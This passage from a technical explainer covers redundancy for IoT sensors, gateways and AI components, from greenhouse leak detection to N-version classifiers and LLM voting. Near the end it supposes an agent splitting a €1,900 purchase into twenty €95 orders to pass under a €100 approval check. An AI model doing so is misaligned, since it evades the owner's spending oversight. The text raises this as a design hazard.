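|---|---|---|---|
| Gas sensor (0.99) | 88 | Three sensors, two-of-three vote | 2.6 |
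| Radio link (0.98) | 175 | Two paths | 3.5 |
| Gateway (0.995) | 44 | Active pair, 95% coverage | 4.6 |
| Valve (0.999) | 8.8 | Still one valve | 8.8 |
| Whole system | 312 | | 19 |

The hours for the parts add up to slightly more than the totals because outages sometimes overlap. With perfect coverage, the gateways would cause 0.2 hours of outage, so nearly all of their 4.6 hours come from failures that the pair mishandles.

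The single valve causes 45% of the remaining outage. A second valve in the same pipe would reduce the total outage to about 11 hours, because either valve can stop the gas. But either valve can also close by mistake and turn off the heating.

Testing the valve may matter more than duplicating it. A valve that rarely moves can be stuck for months before anyone notices. Suppose the figure of 0.999 assumes a test every month, so a stuck valve goes unnoticed for half a month on average. If the grower tests it only once a year, the valve causes 105 hours of outage a year, more than five times the estimate for the whole system.

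### What the estimate missed

The calculation treats every failure as independent. Suppose both gateways and their radio receivers use the same electricity supply, which fails twice a year for 6 hours each time. Suppose also that the three sensors run the same firmware, the software built into a device, and that a flaw in the firmware stops all three once every two years. The grower then needs three days to notice and fix the problem.

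| Cause | Hours of outage a year |
|---|---|
| Separate failures, as estimated | 19 |
| Shared power cut | 12 |
| Shared firmware flaw | 36 |
| Total | 67 |

The true outage is more than three times the estimate, and the system misses one leak in 130 instead of one in 450. More sensors or gateways of the same kind would not reduce the added 48 hours. These two causes would also affect the original chain of single parts, bringing its total outage to about 360 hours, so redundancy cuts the outage by a factor of about five, not the 16 first calculated.

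Each shared cause needs its own remedy. A backup battery can keep the gateways running during a power cut, and a spring can close the valve when power or messages stop. To guard against a bad firmware update, the grower can update one sensor and wait a week before updating the others. This delay doesn't help with a flaw that is already in all three. Ratasich and colleagues cite a bug in the Boeing 787 that could make its power control units shut down the generators after 248 days of uninterrupted operation. Restarting the sensors on different days would keep a flaw of that kind from stopping them all at the same time. Sensors from different suppliers protect against more kinds of flaw, as long as the suppliers don't use the same software.

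Field tests also reveal faults that designers never put in their calculations. Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda (2026), in *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning*, ran a temperature-prediction system in a South African apple store for 24 days. Two sensors sent readings by long-range radio to a gateway, which passed them to a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The system was available 86.31% of the time, and these four faults caused the 79.1 hours of outage:

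- The network gave the computer a new address, and the gateway could no longer forward data to it (48.7 hours).
- A sensor's battery ran out (16.9 hours).
- The computer's power cable failed (12 hours).
- A sensor's battery ran low, until the sensor woke up again by itself (1.5 hours).

A second gateway set to the same address would have failed along with the first. The site also lost its Internet connection for 22.4 hours, but predictions continued because the computer was on site. Taguta and colleagues found a weakness in their own design. The software made a prediction only when a reading arrived from the vibration sensor, although vibration contributed little to the result. This put an unnecessary part in series with the necessary ones. The prototype ran for 24 days, which is too short to give a reliable yearly figure, but the causes of its failures are ordinary enough that designers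 should expect them elsewhere.

### Rebuild a lost measurement from other signals

A system often contains information that can replace a failed sensor, even if nobody installed a spare. Ratasich and colleagues call this implicit redundancy, as opposed to the explicit redundancy of duplicate parts. Their method, self-healing by structural adaptation, stores a graph of measured quantities and the formulas that connect them. When a measurement fails, the software does the following:

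1. It starts from the missing quantity and looks for formulas that could produce it.
2. It traces the inputs of each formula back until it reaches signals that are still arriving.
3. It starts a small program that collects those signals, applies the formulas and publishes the result in place of the lost measurement.
4. It shuts down the failed component, if possible, so that wrong readings do not spread.

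The example is a motorway with roadside radars that track vehicles. If one radar fails, the software takes a vehicle's last position and speed from the previous radar and calculates where the vehicle should be now. A car that was travelling at 30 metres per second two seconds ago should be about 60 metres further on. The estimate will be wrong if the driver has braked. The software can also calculate a car's position from the position of the car behind it and the distance between them, which the rear car's laser sensor measures.

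The same graph can also help find the fault. The software calculates the vehicle's position in several ways and compares the results. If one calculation disagrees with the others, any of its inputs could be wrong, so the software needs a further step to find the faulty one.

In the greenhouse, the gas meter could stand in for the gas sensors:

leak = gas through the meter − gas burned by the heater.

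If the meter shows 2.4 cubic metres an hour and the heater burns 2.0, 0.4 cubic metres an hour is escaping. If the combined error in the two figures can reach 0.1, this method can't detect a smaller leak, whereas a gas sensor might as the gas builds up. The substitute therefore provides a reduced service. Its advantage is diversity, since a firmware flaw in the gas sensors is unlikely to affect the meter. However, the meter doesn't help during a power cut if it reports through the same gateways.

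Someone must write the method's formulas, or software must learn them, and devices from different makers must describe their data in compatible ways. Small devices may be unable to run the method, so it usually needs a larger computer nearby. The motorway example only illustrates the method. Ratasich, Platzer and colleagues later tried comparing related signals on a real prototype rover with unreliable sensors (*Adaptive Fault Detection exploiting Redundancy with Uncertainties in Space and Time*, 2019). Their version allows for measurements that are uncertain, delayed or taken at different times.

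A simpler substitute predicts a sensor's readings from its own past. In *Fault-Tolerant IoT System Using Software-Based "Digital Twin"*, Baranwal, Varada and colleagues (2025) give each of three voting sensors such a "digital twin", which takes the sensor's place in the vote after a failure. They tested two forecasting programs on sensor readings recorded in an Intel laboratory in 2004. One program's forecasts stayed close to the real readings for about a day and the other's for about two days, although the second program predicted battery voltage poorly.

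This approach suits temperature and light, which follow a daily pattern, but it would be dangerous for gas. A twin that has learned from months without a leak will predict no leak. It then always votes against the alarm, so both remaining sensors must detect the gas, and the vote misses more leaks than one sensor alone. The gas meter doesn't have this problem because it measures what is happening now.

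Software can also learn how sensors relate without anyone writing formulas. *Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026) trains a small neural network on 500 hours of normal data from a smart home. During training, all the readings of randomly chosen sensors are hidden over five-minute periods, and the network has to reconstruct them from the other sensors' readings. In use, the system flags a sensor when its readings differ from the reconstruction by more than they ever did in a separate 100 hours of normal data. It then ignores that sensor, which makes further faulty sensors easier to find.

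Borhani and colleagues tested this on recordings from five homes with up to nine residents, with artificial faults added. The system's score for finding faulty sensors was 7.6% higher than the best earlier method's when one sensor was faulty, and 17.6% higher when up to five were. A Raspberry Pi 5 processed a minute of data in less than 5 milliseconds. But a gas leak also breaks the normal pattern, so software of this kind could mistake a correct alarm for a faulty sensor. The designer should prevent the software from silencing the leak alarm.

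### When devices are too small for spares

Boano and colleagues object that fault tolerance usually relies on redundancy, which "collides with the resource constraints of common IoT devices". Extra hardware costs money, takes up space and needs maintenance. Three gas sensors with two-year batteries need three battery changes every two years, and sending every reading over two radio paths roughly doubles the transmission energy. *6G Resilience* (2025), a white paper on future mobile networks, similarly says that second links and large batteries are not always feasible, affordable or sustainable.

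Boano and colleagues propose adapting the devices to their surroundings. For the heat problem, they first measure how the temperature varies at the site and how it affects the radio. Software then picks the highest listening threshold that meets the user's requirements, for instance that at least 85% of messages arrive at all times and at least 95% arrive for nine-tenths of the time. A lower threshold would wake the radio unnecessarily and drain the battery. *Context-awareness for Dependable Low-Power IoT* (2025) likewise recommends protocols that adapt to changing conditions. Adapting in this way needs no extra hardware, but it can't keep a device running once its battery is flat.

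The objection is strongest against giving every device a full set of duplicates. Cheaper forms of redundancy exist, but each has its own weakness.

**Borrowed redundancy** uses equipment installed for another purpose, such as the gas meter. *6G Resilience* suggests that nearby devices could also relay messages when the usual route fails. But the owner of a borrowed device may switch it off or move it, so the designer needs to check regularly that it is still available.

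**Shared redundancy** provides one spare for many users. If ten neighbouring greenhouses each have one gateway, a single spare within radio range of them all can cut the gateway outage at each greenhouse from 44 hours a year to about 1.2, assuming that failures are independent and switching always works. A second gateway for every greenhouse would cut it to 0.2 hours but would take ten extra gateways instead of one. A single spare can't replace all ten gateways if a failure hits the whole neighbourhood. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) notes that power interruptions remove whole blocks of neighbouring sensors at once. Power and Kotonya describe another way to share the load, in which five Raspberry Pis with cameras copied their images to one another. The system survived the loss of two of them by moving the work to the other three.

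**On-demand redundancy** keeps a spare component inactive until the system needs it. *Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents* (2026) applies this to body-worn motion sensors. The software requests another sensor only if the expected benefit justifies using it. In tests with simulated failures, losing the trunk sensor cut the score for recognising activities from 0.696 to 0.365. The software picked the right sensor to restore in 98.5% of these cases.

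On-demand redundancy needs a trigger. Suppose a second gas sensor wakes up only to confirm an alarm from the first. At the error rates used earlier for leak sensors, it is awake for only about 2% of checks. But it can't catch a leak that the first sensor misses, and the pair follows the two-of-two rule, which misses about twice as many leaks as one sensor. The designer can compensate by making the first sensor more sensitive, though it will then wake the second more often.

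### How engineers test these methods

Most of the evidence comes from simulations, recorded data and deliberately injected faults. *A Survey on Resilience in the IoT* (Berger, Eichhammer and colleagues, 2021) found that many papers call a system "resilient" without explaining what that means. The survey selected 41 papers, excluding, among others, proposals without a careful experiment to show that the method worked.

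Some of the tools make such experiments difficult. *Source-Code Analysis of iFogSim for Simulating Distributed IoT Architectures* (2026) examined a simulator for networks of sensors and nearby computers and found no built-in way to make a device or link fail. Users have to program both the failures and the recovery themselves, so they will probably test only the failures they have thought of. Simulations can also underestimate delays. An earlier simulation by Taguta and colleagues estimated a delay of 84 milliseconds between sensor and prediction, but the real system took 555 milliseconds, even without counting the radio link.

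Recovery times are useful only if they include every step. *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) measures recovery from the first sign of trouble that the system can act on until a check confirms that the repair worked. Switching to another sensor took a median of 213 milliseconds, and resetting or partly reconfiguring the hardware took 765. One reset in 20 took longer than about a second. A gas valve that must close within a second of an alarm therefore can't depend on a reset finishing in time.

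Some systems switch to a simpler service after a fault. *TinyAC* (2025) describes small devices that check their own sensor data for gaps and spikes, disable a faulty sensor and switch to a fallback the designer defined in advance. This keeps the device running, but users need to know that they are getting less protection.

A monitoring system that loses its sensors can appear to report that all is well. *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure* (2026) addresses this problem in systems that watch for attacks through several gateways. Its tests used emulated devices, recorded attacks and injected failures. They checked whether the system still reached the right verdict after a failure and, if not, whether it reported that its evidence was incomplete instead of giving the all-clear. The greenhouse display should likewise distinguish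 "no gas detected" from "no reading from the gas sensors".

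## Decide which AI failings redundancy can reduce

Kharchenko and Odarushchenko observe that many connected devices now contain AI, and they reword the goal of a "Dependable Internet of Undependable Things" as "Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence from Untrustworthy Things". The grower adds AI to the greenhouse by installing a camera and a neural network to check the tomato leaves for blight.

Such a device can fail in its platform, meaning the hardware and software that run the network, or in the network itself. The platform has the same faults as any other computer, and the methods described so far apply to it directly. But the network can give a wrong answer even when the platform works perfectly, and using different hardware or programming languages does not prevent that. If the network classifies a diseased leaf as healthy, the grower will get the same wrong answer from running it on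 chips from two different makers.

### Which properties redundancy can improve

Kharchenko and Odarushchenko divide the quality of an AI system into five main properties, one of which, trustworthiness, has six parts. For each property, they judge whether redundancy can make a system better than its components. Kharchenko (2025) repeats these judgements with small changes.

| Property | Can redundancy help? | Proposed means | Main difficulty |
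|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Diverse versions, extra copies | Reducing the total error |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | Yes | Diverse versions | Finding versions that respond differently to the same input |
| Resilience (recovering and adapting) | Yes | Diverse versions, extra copies, reconfiguration, action before a failure | Predicting failures reliably |
| Safety | Yes | Diverse versions, extra copies | Common-cause failures |
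| Security | Partly | Diverse versions, for integrity and availability | Confidentiality may suffer, because the weakest version can leak the data |
| Responsibility (meeting users' expectations within ethical and legal norms, and reporting violations) | Yes | Diverse versions, extra copies, reconfiguration | It depends on other properties, such as explainability |
| Explainability | No | None | Redundancy can make the system harder to explain |
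| Ethics | Not in general | Diverse versions, in special cases | The versions must react differently to unacceptable options |
| Lawfulness | Not in general | The same | The same |

The table leaves out diversity, the sixth part of trustworthiness, because it is also the means of achieving trustworthiness. The 2024 paper also lists repetition as a way to improve accuracy, but the 2025 paper omits it. Omitting it seems right for an ordinary classifier, which gives the same answer every time it is given the same picture.

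Neither paper backs these entries with measurements, and the entry for responsibility is hard to reconcile with those for ethics and lawfulness. If responsibility includes acting within ethical and legal norms, redundancy can't fully improve it without also improving the other two.

### Two entries tested

The entry for robustness has some experimental support. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined three image classifiers of different designs and attacked them with pictures of traffic signs, changing the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases a network's error. Single classifiers became much less accurate under attack, and the combination stayed more accurate than they did.

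How the system combined the answers also mattered. A majority vote gives no answer if the three classifiers name three different signs, and it ignores how sure each classifier is. Suppose two classifiers each give a 55% chance that a speed limit sign says 70 and a 45% chance that it says 20, while the third gives 5% for 70 and 95% for 20. A majority vote chooses 70. Adding up the probabilities gives 1.15 for 70 and 1.85 for 20, so the system chooses 20.

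Gao and colleagues added up probabilities in this way and gave more weight to classifiers whose typical mistakes are less dangerous. For example, reading a speed limit of 20 as 70 is much more dangerous than confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing. The method depends on realistic probabilities, but a network can be very confident and wrong. An attacker who can test pictures on all three classifiers can also search for a picture that fools the combination.

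Kharchenko and Odarushchenko count fairness as part of ethics, and a majority vote among fair models can be unfair. Suppose the grower uses three AI models to choose seasonal workers, and calls a model fair if it accepts the same share of applicants from each of two groups. Each group has three applicants, and each model accepts one from each group. All three models choose the same person from the first group, but each chooses a different person from the second. A majority vote then accepts one applicant from the first group and nobody from the second.

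If three models learned from the same biased hiring records, they would share the bias, and a vote among them would preserve it. Kharchenko and Odarushchenko think diverse versions could help if they react differently to ethically unacceptable options. But the designer would first have to list the situations in which such options arise.

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, gives a more basic reason for doubt. Whether an agent acts ethically depends partly on what it knows and how it decides, which its outputs don't reveal. In his example, an agent is dishonest if it asserts something its own store of knowledge marks as false. A voter receives only the assertion, so it can't distinguish a lie from a mistake.

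Some legal requirements are easier to handle. If the law sets a minimum number of days between spraying and harvest, a simple checker can block any earlier harvest. Sifakis points out that blocking a forbidden action does not show that the agent understands the rule, but a working checker is enough for the people who eat the tomatoes.

### The two-channel model

Kharchenko and Odarushchenko support their case for diversity with a model of two AI channels, which is meant to work as long as either channel does. For each version of the AI, they divide the possible inputs into three sets:

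- inputs that the version handles correctly;
- inputs on which its behaviour is uncertain;
- inputs on which it may behave unsafely.

For the blight detector, a blurred picture might belong to the second set, and a picture of a diseased leaf that the network calls healthy would belong to the third. If both channels run the same version, they have the same bad inputs. If they run different versions, the model counts only the inputs that are uncertain for both or unsafe for both. The probability that the system works is

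P = [P₀ + (1−P₀)P_D] × (1 − P_U − P_S) × P_R.

Here P₀ is the probability that a channel's hardware and software are running, P_U and P_S are the probabilities of an uncertain input and an unsafe input, and P_R is the probability that the checking and switching equipment works. The paper doesn't define P_D, but its place in the formula suggests that it is the probability that the other channel takes over successfully after a failure.

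In their example, 10% of inputs are bad for a single version and 2% are bad for both. If everything else works perfectly, the risk falls from 10% to 2%, and they conclude that diversity makes the system five times safer. The example allows for some overlap between the versions, since only 1% of inputs would be bad for both if the versions were independent.

The fivefold gain depends heavily on the other assumptions. Kharchenko and Odarushchenko expect the equipment for two different versions to be less reliable than that for two identical ones. If it works 97% of the time instead of 99%, the risk is 4.9% with different versions and 10.9% with identical ones, so the gain is only 2.2-fold. They also say that an input counts as unsafe if it is uncertain for one version and unsafe for the other, but their formula omits such inputs. If these make up another 1% of inputs, the risk is 3% and the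 gain is 3.3-fold.

The probabilities come from counting inputs, which works only if all inputs are equally likely. If the shared 2% are pictures taken in poor light, for example, they could easily make up half of the pictures in December.

Kharchenko (2025) links the three sets to training. The network works correctly on inputs it has learned correctly, incorrectly on those it has learned wrongly, and unpredictably on those it has never learned. This is a useful way to think about the causes of errors, but it is hard to apply because almost every new picture of a leaf differs from all the training pictures, and the network still gets most of them right. A designer would need to decide which new pictures are similar enough to count as learned.

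### When the versions disagree

The claimed fivefold gain also assumes that the system always follows the right version when only one is bad. Each version is bad on 10% of inputs and both are bad on 2%, so exactly one is bad on 16% (8% for each version). The model counts all of that 16% as successes. But its built-in tests only check whether each channel's hardware and software are running, so a network that calls a diseased leaf healthy still passes.

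If the system chooses at random whenever exactly one version is bad, it goes wrong on half of those inputs. The risk is then 2% + 8% = 10%, the same as for one version. This is true for any amount of overlap, because choosing at random between two versions only gives their average error rate. If the system picks the right version with probability q, the risk is

2% + 16% × (1−q).

| Chance of picking the right version | Risk | Improvement over one version |
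|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | None |
| 75% | 6% | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 3.6% | 2.8 times |
| 100% | 2% | 5 times |

Nagao and Machida (2026) state in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* that, with any voting method, reliability lies between the share of cases that all versions get right and the share that at least one gets right. Here these limits are 82% and 98%. Kharchenko and Odarushchenko's result is the upper limit, and a poor voting method could do worse than a single version.

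One way to get closer to 98% is to add an analyser that examines each input and selects a version to handle it, as the scheme in Kharchenko's 2025 paper does. In the greenhouse, the analyser might send dark pictures to a network that the grower trained on dark pictures. It has to recognise which inputs each version handles badly, and the paper gives no figures for how often it succeeds.

A third version could also settle disagreements, but it will probably be less accurate than usual on them, because inputs that one version gets wrong tend to be difficult. If it settles 80% of disagreements correctly, the risk is 5.2%.

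A system that can stop safely when its versions disagree doesn't have to choose between their answers. Out of 1,000 pictures, one version gets 100 wrong. If the grower uses two versions and inspects the plant whenever they disagree, at most 20 mistakes go unnoticed, but the grower has 160 plants to inspect. This is better than relying on one version if an unnecessary stop is less than half as bad as a mistake. Inspecting a plant easily meets that condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway may not.

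If only one kind of mistake is dangerous, the system doesn't need to choose or stop. Suppose the 10% and 2% refer only to diseased leaves that the networks miss. If the grower treats a plant whenever either network reports blight, the share of missed cases falls to 2%, but the grower must accept the false alarms from both networks, as with the one-of-two leak alarm. The fivefold claim therefore holds for one kind of error at a time.

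### Identical copies of an AI model

Some guidance recommends redundancy without diversity. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, advises developers to deploy multiple identical AI components, such as two brake controllers. The system accepts a result only if the copies agree, and a person can review any disagreements. The pattern's stated purpose is to prevent an AI system from acting unethically.

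CSIRO's examples are mostly about hardware. Tesla's driving computer has two AI chips whose outputs must match, and Waymo's cars have spare braking and steering systems. Using two chips protects well against one of them miscalculating, but if the network itself mistakes a lorry for open road, both chips will produce the same error.

*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly recommends redundant AI components that are identical "or functionally equivalent". Identical copies can take over from one that is overloaded or wrongly configured, and they let engineers try out a new version while the old one keeps running. The paper also lists protection against attacks on the AI as a benefit of redundancy. Whether the components are identical is crucial for that purpose, because a picture that fools one copy of a network fools every copy.

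An error that a network has learned behaves like a solid design fault, so every copy repeats it. Copies can still give different answers if they receive different inputs. (Copies of a language model can also differ because the software picks words partly at random, which a later section covers.)

Nagao and Machida's experiment shows how much different inputs help. They recorded 2,000 pictures from each of five cameras on a car in a driving simulator and counted every object that a detector missed or wrongly reported. The last column gives a standard detection score, between 0 and 1, for a system that keeps an object if at least half of its versions report it.

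| Arrangement | Objects wrong in all versions | Objects correct in all versions | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 19.4% | 80.6% | 0.522 |
| Same detector, two cameras | 15.5% | 77% | 0.436 |
| Same detector, five cameras | 9.7% | 69% | 0.374 |
| Two different detectors, one camera | 9.6% | 73% | 0.580 |
| Five different detectors, one camera | 4.4% | 63% | 0.559 |

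A second detector of a different design removed about as many shared errors as four extra cameras did, but the designs had to differ substantially. When Nagao and Machida paired the first detector with an older model from the same family, both were still wrong on about 16% of objects. When they paired it with FCOS, a detector of a different design, both were wrong on about 8%.

The scores in the last column support the point about disagreements. Adding cameras reduced the errors that all versions shared but lowered the score, because the voting rule didn't make good use of the extra information. The comparison slightly disadvantages the extra cameras, since the correct answers were the objects visible from the central camera. Using different detectors raised the score only a little. The best single detector scored 0.588, more than all five together, and the best result for this voting rule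 was 0.609, with four detectors.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a way to measure such gains for programs written by language models. Its measure, "redundancy effectiveness", is the gain from voting divided by the gain there would be if the programs failed independently. Suppose three programs are each right 90% of the time. If they failed independently, a majority vote would be right 97.2% of the time, a gain of 7.2 percentage points. If the vote is actually right 92.8% of the time, the gain is 2.8 points and the effectiveness is 39%. Identical programs gain nothing from voting, so their effectiveness is zero.

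A high score on this measure can hide a serious problem. By the same calculation, the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had an effectiveness of about 94%, yet a vote among three failed about 40 times as often as it would have if the programs had failed independently. The measure therefore can't replace the reliability of the vote. The paper uses both because a vote among strong programs can be very reliable and still gain little from redundancy if the programs tend to fail together.

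### Does the old argument carry over?

Engineers have used redundancy to build reliable systems from unreliable relays, sensors and programs. The argument that redundancy will work the same way for unreliable AI models needs five premises. These hold much better for a classifier, such as the blight detector, than for an agent built on a language model, such as one the grower might use to plan work and order supplies.

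| Premise | Blight classifier | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody or something can recognise a failure | Sometimes, but often late | Often only by checking the work |
| The system can compare outputs | Yes | Only if the designer restricts their form |
| The versions fail for different reasons | Partly | Doubtful |
| Error rates stay stable | While conditions stay the same | Not a safe assumption |
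| The component does not adapt to its supervision | Yes, unless somebody retrains it | Not a safe assumption |

A broken relay is usually easy to notice, but a classifier that misses blight gives a normal-looking answer. The grower may find out only when the plant wilts, which is too late for the plant but provides data for measuring the error rate. An agent's mistakes can be harder to find. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a study based on interviews with practitioners, describes the "8 out of 10 correct" problem. If eight answers in ten are right and nobody can tell which ones, the user has to check all ten.

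Long tasks make this worse. Sifakis calculates that an agent with 90% accuracy per step completes ten steps correctly only 35% of the time, if errors are independent and uncorrected. If the agent had two versions with the error rates from the two-channel model, and the system could always pick the right one, the chance of success would rise to 82%. If the system instead stopped whenever the versions disagreed, it would finish only 17% of its ten-step tasks.

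The classifier's outputs are easy to compare because it chooses from a fixed list of diseases. An object detector needs a rule for deciding when two answers match, and Nagao and Machida required the two outlines to overlap by at least half of their combined area. The agent's outputs have no such simple rule. One version might order 20 kilograms of fertiliser now, and another might order 10 kilograms now and 10 next week. Both plans may be fine, but combining half of each would not be. Sifakis notes that judging such outputs often takes human interpretation, so judges can disagree. The versions must also propose orders rather than place them, or the grower will receive several deliveries.

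Differences in design, training data and cameras all help classifiers to fail for different reasons. Kharchenko (2025) also suggests training the versions further on different data and using different methods to check their health. As the students' programs showed, the versions don't have to be fully independent to be useful. Language models are a harder case, because suppliers train them on much of the same public text. (A later section gives measurements of how often they make the same mistakes.)

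The fourth premise matters because voting magnifies changes in the components' error rate. Suppose three independent classifiers are each wrong 5% of the time in summer, so a majority vote is wrong 0.7% of the time. In winter, poor light raises each classifier's error rate to 20%, and the vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. A fourfold increase in the classifiers' error rate has increased the system's error rate 14-fold.

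Testing in difficult conditions doesn't fully solve this. Sifakis reports that AI drivers that cope with a hard case in simulated traffic sometimes fail an easier one, though engineers often assume this won't happen. Engineers also have no accepted way to measure how much of a network's possible behaviour a set of tests has covered. A small change in wording can alter the language-model agent's result, and the supplier may update the model without the grower noticing.

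Relays can't respond to the voter that checks them, and neither can a classifier while its settings stay fixed, but retraining can change this. Suppose the grower retrains three classifiers on new pictures, using their own majority vote as the correct answer. Whenever two are wrong, the third learns their mistake, and the three gradually lose the diversity that made the vote useful.

An agent can adapt without retraining because it can read about the rules it works under. Suppose the grower must approve every order over €100, and the agent needs supplies worth €1,900. It could place 20 orders of €95, and each would pass the check. The agent could do this without intending to deceive anyone, because splitting the order is the easiest way to finish the task. Sifakis points out more generally that a filter that checks one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence of permitted actions. Here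 the remedy is to limit total weekly spending.

Different methods need different premises, so the designer can choose a method whose premises hold. Voting needs versions whose outputs can be compared and whose failures have different causes. Switching to a spare requires a way to recognise that the first component has failed. An exact checker needs only the first premise to hold for the property it checks, and it works even if the versions share every mistake. The designer can also make more of the premises true by narrowing the agent's job. If the agent may only propose a vent opening between 0% and 100%, the system can compare proposals from several versions, and a simple controller can take over when the temperature approaches its limit.

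## Combine language models by voting, decomposition and fallback

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. Asking several times and taking a vote can remove errors of this kind. Suppose the grower uses a language model to check suppliers' invoices against deliveries. The system could work as follows:

1. Split the task into small steps, such as finding the quantity on one invoice.
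2. Define when two answers match. "20 kg" matches "20 kilograms" but not "20 bags".
3. Sample several answers, without showing any model the others' answers.
4. Vote, and accept an answer only if it leads by a set margin.
5. Escalate the question to a stronger model or to the grower if no answer gets that lead within a set number of tries.
6. Record which model and version gave each answer, so that the grower can trace a run of errors to a change of model.

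### Sample one model or several

The answers in step 3 can come from one model or from different ones, and the choice determines which errors the vote removes.

| Source of the error | Sampling one model repeatedly | Voting across models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in picking words | Removes most errors | Removes many errors |
| A mistake that one model usually makes | No help | Helps if most of the others get it right |
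| A mistake that most models make | No help | No help |
| An unclear invoice | Reveals the problem if the answers differ | The same |

*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) notes that repeated sampling finds the answer the model gives most often. That answer may be wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If the model is right 70% of the time, a majority of nine samples is right 90% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy.

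Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured how consistent models are on questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, their average fell to 85.8%. All five reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they could solve these problems, but not reliably. Repeated sampling helps if a model gets a question wrong only on some tries, but not if it always fails on a particular variant. The questions are harder for models than everyday ones because Kelly and colleagues built them from questions that some model had already got wrong.

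Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and voting across models is also poorly suited to them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analysed the failures of 24 models on visual tasks. When five or more models failed a task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason.

Agreement among samples is also a weak sign that the answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course asked models hard science questions, repeating each question 50 times. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A smaller model from the same family was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Newer models do much better on these questions, so the 48% is out of date, but a model can still give the same wrong answer consistently. Part of the consistency came from the order of the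 answer options, so a designer can make the samples more independent by shuffling the options each time.

### A million steps without an error

Long tasks need much lower error rates than single questions. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time makes its first mistake after about 100 steps on average. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to complete more than a million steps. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

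Each call to the model dealt with a single move. The prompt gave the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The system kept sampling until one answer led every other by k votes. If a step has two possible answers and each sample is independently right with probability p, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ).

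To see why, we can take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead and swap its right and wrong votes, which gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1−p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins.

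At p = 0.99, each extra vote of lead multiplies these odds by 99:

| Lead required (k) | Samples per step, on average | Wrong steps expected in a million | Chance of no errors in a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 2.04 | 102 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 5 | 5.10 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

The number of samples rises slowly because most steps end after the first k votes. Waiting for a lead of two votes errs a third as often as taking the best of three and needs barely more samples than the 2.02 that best of three takes on average.

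Small steps are essential because two samples would rarely match from beginning to end if each call had to produce many moves. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that, with p still at 0.99, having each call produce 100 moves instead of one multiplies the total cost by 2.7, and having it produce 1,000 multiplies the cost by about 23,000.

The actual run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and required a three-vote lead. It solved the puzzle without an error. The system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words), and sampled again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. Discarding suspect answers helped mainly by reducing the number of steps on which the first two votes were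 both wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues chose a convenient task. Every step has one correct answer, the system can compare answers exactly, and a few lines of ordinary code would solve the puzzle. They also gave the model the strategy, so the experiment tested whether it could carry out a known plan, which is easier than finding one.

### When the model usually gets a step wrong

The formula also assumes that p is the same at every step. Suppose instead that on one step in 10,000, the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. A million steps then include 100 of these. A larger lead makes each of them less likely to come out right:

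| Lead required (k) | Chance that the right answer wins such a step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 10 | 2% |

Even with k = 1, the best choice for these steps, the probability of getting all 100 right is about 10⁻⁴⁰, so no value of k makes the task likely to succeed. Meyerson and colleagues' main condition is therefore that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one at any step. Their run succeeded, although a few steps had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason and one step took 18 rounds of sampling.

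Slow votes like that one can indicate that a step is unreliable. With k = 4, an ordinary step takes about four samples, while a step with p = 0.4 takes 13 on average. If the system escalated every step still undecided after eight votes, it would escalate about 57 of the 100 bad steps and only about 46 of the other 999,900. But about 36 wrong answers would still win within eight votes. The check would also miss nearly every step on which the model gave the wrong answer 99% of the time, because nearly all of those votes would end 4–0.

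More samples of the same kind can't fix such a step, but rewording the question might, because a particular wording sometimes triggers the mistake. If that fails, the step needs a different model, an ordinary program or a person.

### Errors that models share

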